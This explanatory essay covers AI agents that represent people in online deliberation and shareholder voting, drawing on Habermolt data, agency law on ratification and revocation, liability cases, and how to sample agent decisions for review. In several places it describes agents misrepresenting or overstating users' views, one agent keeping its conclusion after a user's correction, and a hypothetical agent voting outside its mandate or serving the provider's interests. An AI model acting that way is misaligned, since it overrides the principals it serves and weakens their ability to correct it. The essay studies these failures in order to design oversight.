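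By May 2026 Habermolt had accumulated 140 discussions, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with a maximum of 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views, so the interviews may not explain the whole gap. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, averaged 0.747, which suggests that the similarity doesn't come from one model. Agents whose memories held more text about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

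The winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared the platform's method with nine others on ten discussions, using two language models as judges. Both judges rated the platform's statements the most representative of the agents' views, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, though the judges' ratings conflicted on whether those statements represented the agents.

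### Few users correct their agents

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. It is unlikely that the other 83 had all read their agents' opinions and agreed with them. The platform has about 15 opinions per agent. If one opinion in ten misrepresented its user, and the errors were independent, an agent with 15 opinions would have a 79% chance of having misrepresented its user at least once.

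The platform's builders admit they designed revision as an afterthought. Low and Duys write in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that getting people to come back at all is at least as hard as representing them. They think people don't check when the outcome won't affect anything they care about. The investor might not check either, because her shares will hardly ever decide a vote.

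The few corrections give some idea of what a review can catch. In 12 exchanges, a user told the agent what was wrong with an opinion, and 9 of these ended with the user saving a new version. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out. One complained about jargon: "I don't even know what this is saying". About half of the complaints followed an email that deliberately featured risky opinions, so they aren't a fair sample of the agents' mistakes.

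The platform's prompt may have caused some of these mistakes. In it, the builders instruct agents to open with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however" and never present both sides. An agent that follows these rules will tend to overstate the views of anyone who has mixed feelings.

Rewrites can fail too. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point in its new version but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

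### A wrong record or a changed mind

When a user corrects an opinion, the platform usually also updates the agent's memory, which should improve later opinions. But it doesn't correct earlier ones that contain the same mistake. The user would have to find and fix those herself, which takes longer the more her agent has done.

Suppose the investor discovers in September that her agent's record of her preferences is wrong. She supports emissions targets for a company's own operations, but the agent wrote down that she supports all emissions targets, including those for suppliers. It has already voted for a dozen supplier targets. Correcting the record will change how the agent votes in future, but it won't undo the votes already cast.

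If she clicks "my agent got this wrong", the provider should find every vote that relied on the faulty line, change those that are still open, and tell her about the rest. It should also count these votes as errors in its accuracy figures and check whether the same interview question misled other clients' agents.

If she clicks "I have changed my mind", the twelve votes were right when the agent cast them. The provider should record the date of her new view, apply it to open and future votes, and leave its accuracy figures unchanged. If clients correct 20 votes and 8 of the corrections reflect a change of mind, the agent made 12 errors. A provider that counts all 20 as errors will overstate the number by two-thirds.

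Habermolt can't do this yet, because it stores each user's memory as one block of free text. Low and colleagues recommend splitting the memory into items that users can edit separately, and linking each item to the opinions it influenced.

### When silence counts as approval

Suppose the investor's agent votes at an airline, though her mandate forbids it, and she doesn't object. A court might have to decide whether she ratified the vote. The American Law Institute defines ratification as affirming an earlier act, which then takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it.

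A user doesn't ratify her agent's actions by ignoring her email. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who has full knowledge of the relevant events. California's version, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (on Justia), quotes a ruling that implied approval requires just as much knowledge as express approval. Clicking "approve all" under a list of fifty votes would also be weak evidence of ratification, because the approval has to identify the act.

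Silence is riskier once she knows what happened. Harris writes in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* that a principal who knows the material facts can be bound by waiting too long to express disapproval. So if she opens the report, sees the airline vote and does nothing for months, the vote may bind her. She could also be liable to a third party who relied on the agent and was harmed, if she knew they might rely on it and took no reasonable steps to warn them.

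She can't ratify only the parts she likes. If her agent gave up the aviation exception in return for a 7% target for power companies, she can't keep the target and reject the concession.

A provider should record whether the absent person opened each report, and shouldn't treat an unopened report as evidence that its agent was right. ExxonMobil's yearly reminders raise the same problem.

### Ending the authority

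The investor can dismiss her agent whenever she likes, even if she has agreed not to. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the main exceptions are powers given as security, such as one that protects a lender, and voting proxies that comply with a statute on irrevocable proxies. The table shows when an ordinary agent's authority ends, treating the provider as the agent.

| Event | When the authority ends |
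|---|---|
| She revokes it | When the provider has notice |
| She dies | When the provider has notice of her death |
| She loses the capacity to decide | When the provider has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it |
| The provider closes down | When it begins the process of closing, unless the law provides otherwise |

The notice rules suit a human agent, who would probably hear that a client had died, but software will keep voting until somebody stops it. If the investor dies in March and her family informs the provider in May, her agent still had authority when it voted in April. The twelve-month limit in her mandate at least prevents it from voting for years.

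She can also state in writing that the agent's authority should continue if she loses capacity. The agent could then keep voting her shares, but nobody could correct its record of her views unless she had named someone to do it. She would do better to let the authority lapse, or to name a relative who can review how the agent votes and dismiss it.

Dismissing the agent doesn't always stop others from relying on it, because its apparent authority can outlast its actual authority. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for someone because of that person's own words or conduct. If the investor dismisses her agent on Monday but the voting platform still has her instruction to accept its ballots, the platform could reasonably count a ballot that arrives on Tuesday.

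State laws protect third parties in similar ways. California's *Civil Code section 2356* deals with voting proxies separately, but otherwise a genuine transaction binds the principal or her heirs if the other party didn't actually know that she had dismissed the agent, died or lost capacity. So the investor should notify the platform as well as the provider, and a good provider would offer one button that does both.

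Appointing a new agent may not dismiss the old one. Under the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 556.210* (2023), a new power of attorney, a document authorising someone to act for another person, leaves earlier ones in force unless it says otherwise. In shareholder voting, however, a later valid proxy card normally replaces an earlier one for the same shares and meeting, which makes it simpler for shareholders to change their minds. But if the investor tries out two AI agents at once, the one that votes last may decide her vote by accident. Her mandate should say that it replaces all earlier ones, and the platform should accept ballots from only one agent at a time.

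### Who bears the loss

Once a vote is final, the company will normally count it, and the investor's only remedy is against the provider. A human agent who votes outside his authority breaks a duty to his principal, but it is less clear what the investor can claim when software does this.

The American retailer Target changed its terms in March 2026 so that any order placed by its AI shopping assistant counts as authorised by the customer, even if the assistant makes a mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). But the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that courts might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on users because it is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

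Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or share the fault with others. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) therefore advises companies to document who is responsible for what. The word "used" could also cover the investor if her agent harmed someone else.

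Courts disagree about whether to treat AI software as a tool or an agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under a federal anti-hacking law and won an order to stop the assistant. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out that order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person". But in a case against the software company Workday, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that an AI tool for screening job applicants acted as the employer's agent, PYMNTS reports.

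If the investor's agent is just her tool, its votes look like her own acts. But the appeals court limited its ruling to the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the ruling also relied on the assistant working through a browser on the user's own computer. Many newer agents run on their provider's machines. Wu would instead ask whose errand the agent was running. By that test, an agent that misreads a proposal is still running the investor's errand, but one that supports an airline's board to please the provider's customers is running the provider's.

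A provider might also argue that she could have checked the votes herself. In June 2026, a German court rejected Google's similar argument that users could check its AI search summaries for themselves, and held the company liable for the summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). That case concerned published statements, so it is only a rough guide to votes. But the defence would be weak here too, because having to check every vote would defeat the purpose of a proxy.

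American law on who is liable when an AI agent goes rogue may stay unsettled for a while. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Congress is drafting bills, and one proposal would make providers fiduciaries.

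Even a clear right to sue might not help the investor much. A wrong vote on a hundred shares rarely changes a result, so she would struggle to prove that it lost her money. A contract could avoid this problem by setting a fixed refund for every vote the agent casts against her instructions. The provider would then have a reason to prevent errors too small to sue over, but also a reason not to look for them, so she needs her own way to find them.

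### Reviewing 20 decisions out of 200

Suppose her agent contributes to 200 decisions a year and misrepresents her in 20 of them. If she reviews 20 decisions at random, she will find 2 errors on average. She has about an 11% chance of finding none and concluding that the agent is perfect. If she finds 2, the true number could be anywhere from 3 to about 60.

She could instead review the decisions that matter most to her. Say she values 20 of the decisions at 9 points each and the other 180 at 1 point each. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time in both groups, it makes 2 errors on the important decisions and 18 on the rest. The errors in each group then put 18 points at stake, half of the total.

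Or she could review the 20 decisions with the highest risk scores, as Habermolt's emails encourage users to do. Low and colleagues don't report how accurate their scores are. The table assumes that half of those 20 decisions are errors, and that risk scores are unrelated to importance.

| Which 20 decisions she reviews | Errors found, out of 20 | Points found, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 3.6 |
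| Most important | 2 | 18 |
| Highest risk score | 10 | 18 |

She can do better by multiplying the two measures to get each decision's expected loss. A decision worth 9 points with a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of 0.45 points, slightly more than the 0.40 for a decision worth 1 point with a 40% chance. If the chances are accurate, reviewing decisions in order of expected loss finds the most lost points.

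But a risk score can miss some errors. Habermolt's judge compares each action with the agent's memory, so if the memory is wrong, an opinion that repeats the mistake looks safe. Suppose 8 of the 20 errors come from mistakes in the investor's record. A review by risk score might never reach them, while a random review of 20 decisions would find 0.8 of them on average. That is few, but finding one could expose all the other votes that relied on the same line of the record.

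Only a random sample, of these, also gives a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If she found 10 errors among the 20 riskiest decisions and assumed that the rest were similar, she would put the agent's error rate at 50% when it is really 10%.

She could therefore review the 15 decisions with the highest expected loss and 5 chosen at random. Five are too few to tell her much about her own agent, but the provider can pool them with other clients' random reviews, as it can with test votes. The pooled estimate is unbiased only if the clients who respond are typical, which experience with Habermolt makes doubtful. Paying a random group of clients to complete their reviews would help reduce this bias.

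Reviewing 20 decisions a year, at three minutes each, would take her an hour. She should do as many of these reviews as possible in the ten days between the agent's notice and the voting deadline, because a shareholder vote, unlike a Habermolt opinion, can't be revised after it closes.

### What the record must contain

Reviews and refunds depend on a record of what the agent did. Fortune (2026) reports that when an AI agent makes a purchase, the shop may recognise the company that provides the agent but not the particular agent, and the payment service may label the customer differently from the shop. Investigators who match these labels can find the transaction, but they still need proof that the user authorised it.

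Votes pass through a provider, a broker and a voting platform, so they have the same weakness. A usable record of a vote would include:

- labels for the investor, the provider and her particular agent that all three companies share
- the mandate in force, with the times at which she granted, changed or revoked it
- the exact text of the proposal that the agent read, and the version of the model it ran on
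- the lines of her record that it relied on, and how confident it was
- the vote, the time the agent cast it and the platform's confirmation
- each report the provider sent her, when she opened it and how she replied, including whether she was correcting a mistake or had changed her mind

Suppose she finds that the agent voted at an airline. If the mandate in force didn't exclude airlines, she needs to fix the mandate. If it did exclude them, the agent exceeded its authority and she has a claim against the provider. If she had already dismissed the agent, she can use the recorded times to check whether the provider failed to stop the agent or the platform accepted a ballot after learning of the dismissal. If she opened a report of the vote in April but didn't complain until November, the provider can argue that she accepted the vote.
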